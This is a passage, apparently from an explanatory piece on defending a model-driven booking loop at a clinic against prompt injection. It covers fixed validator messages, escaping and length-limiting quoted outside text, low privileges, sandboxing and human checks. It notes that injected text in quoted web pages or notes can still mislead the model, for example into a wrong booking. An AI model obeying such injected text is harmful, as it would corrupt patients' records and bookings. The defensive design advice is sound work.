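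Fixed messages can still list valid alternatives, which helped a lot in the text games, as long as the alternatives come from a source that outsiders can't edit. The clinic could draw them from its staff list, but not from other patients' notes.

Sometimes the validator has to quote outside text, for example when a test fails on a particular web page. Escaping replaces quotation marks, line breaks and similar characters with harmless codes, so the text can't break out of its field and be mistaken for another part of the message. A length limit leaves less room for an attack. Neither measure guarantees safety, because the model still reads the words and a short sentence can be enough to carry an attack.

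Low privileges limit the damage if an attack succeeds. The generator in the clinic's loop only needs to return a draft record, not to read other patients' records, send email or change the validator. Code from a coding agent should run in an isolated environment without passwords or unrestricted internet access. An injected sentence could still produce a wrong booking, so if a record involved quoted outside text, a person should check it against the original request.
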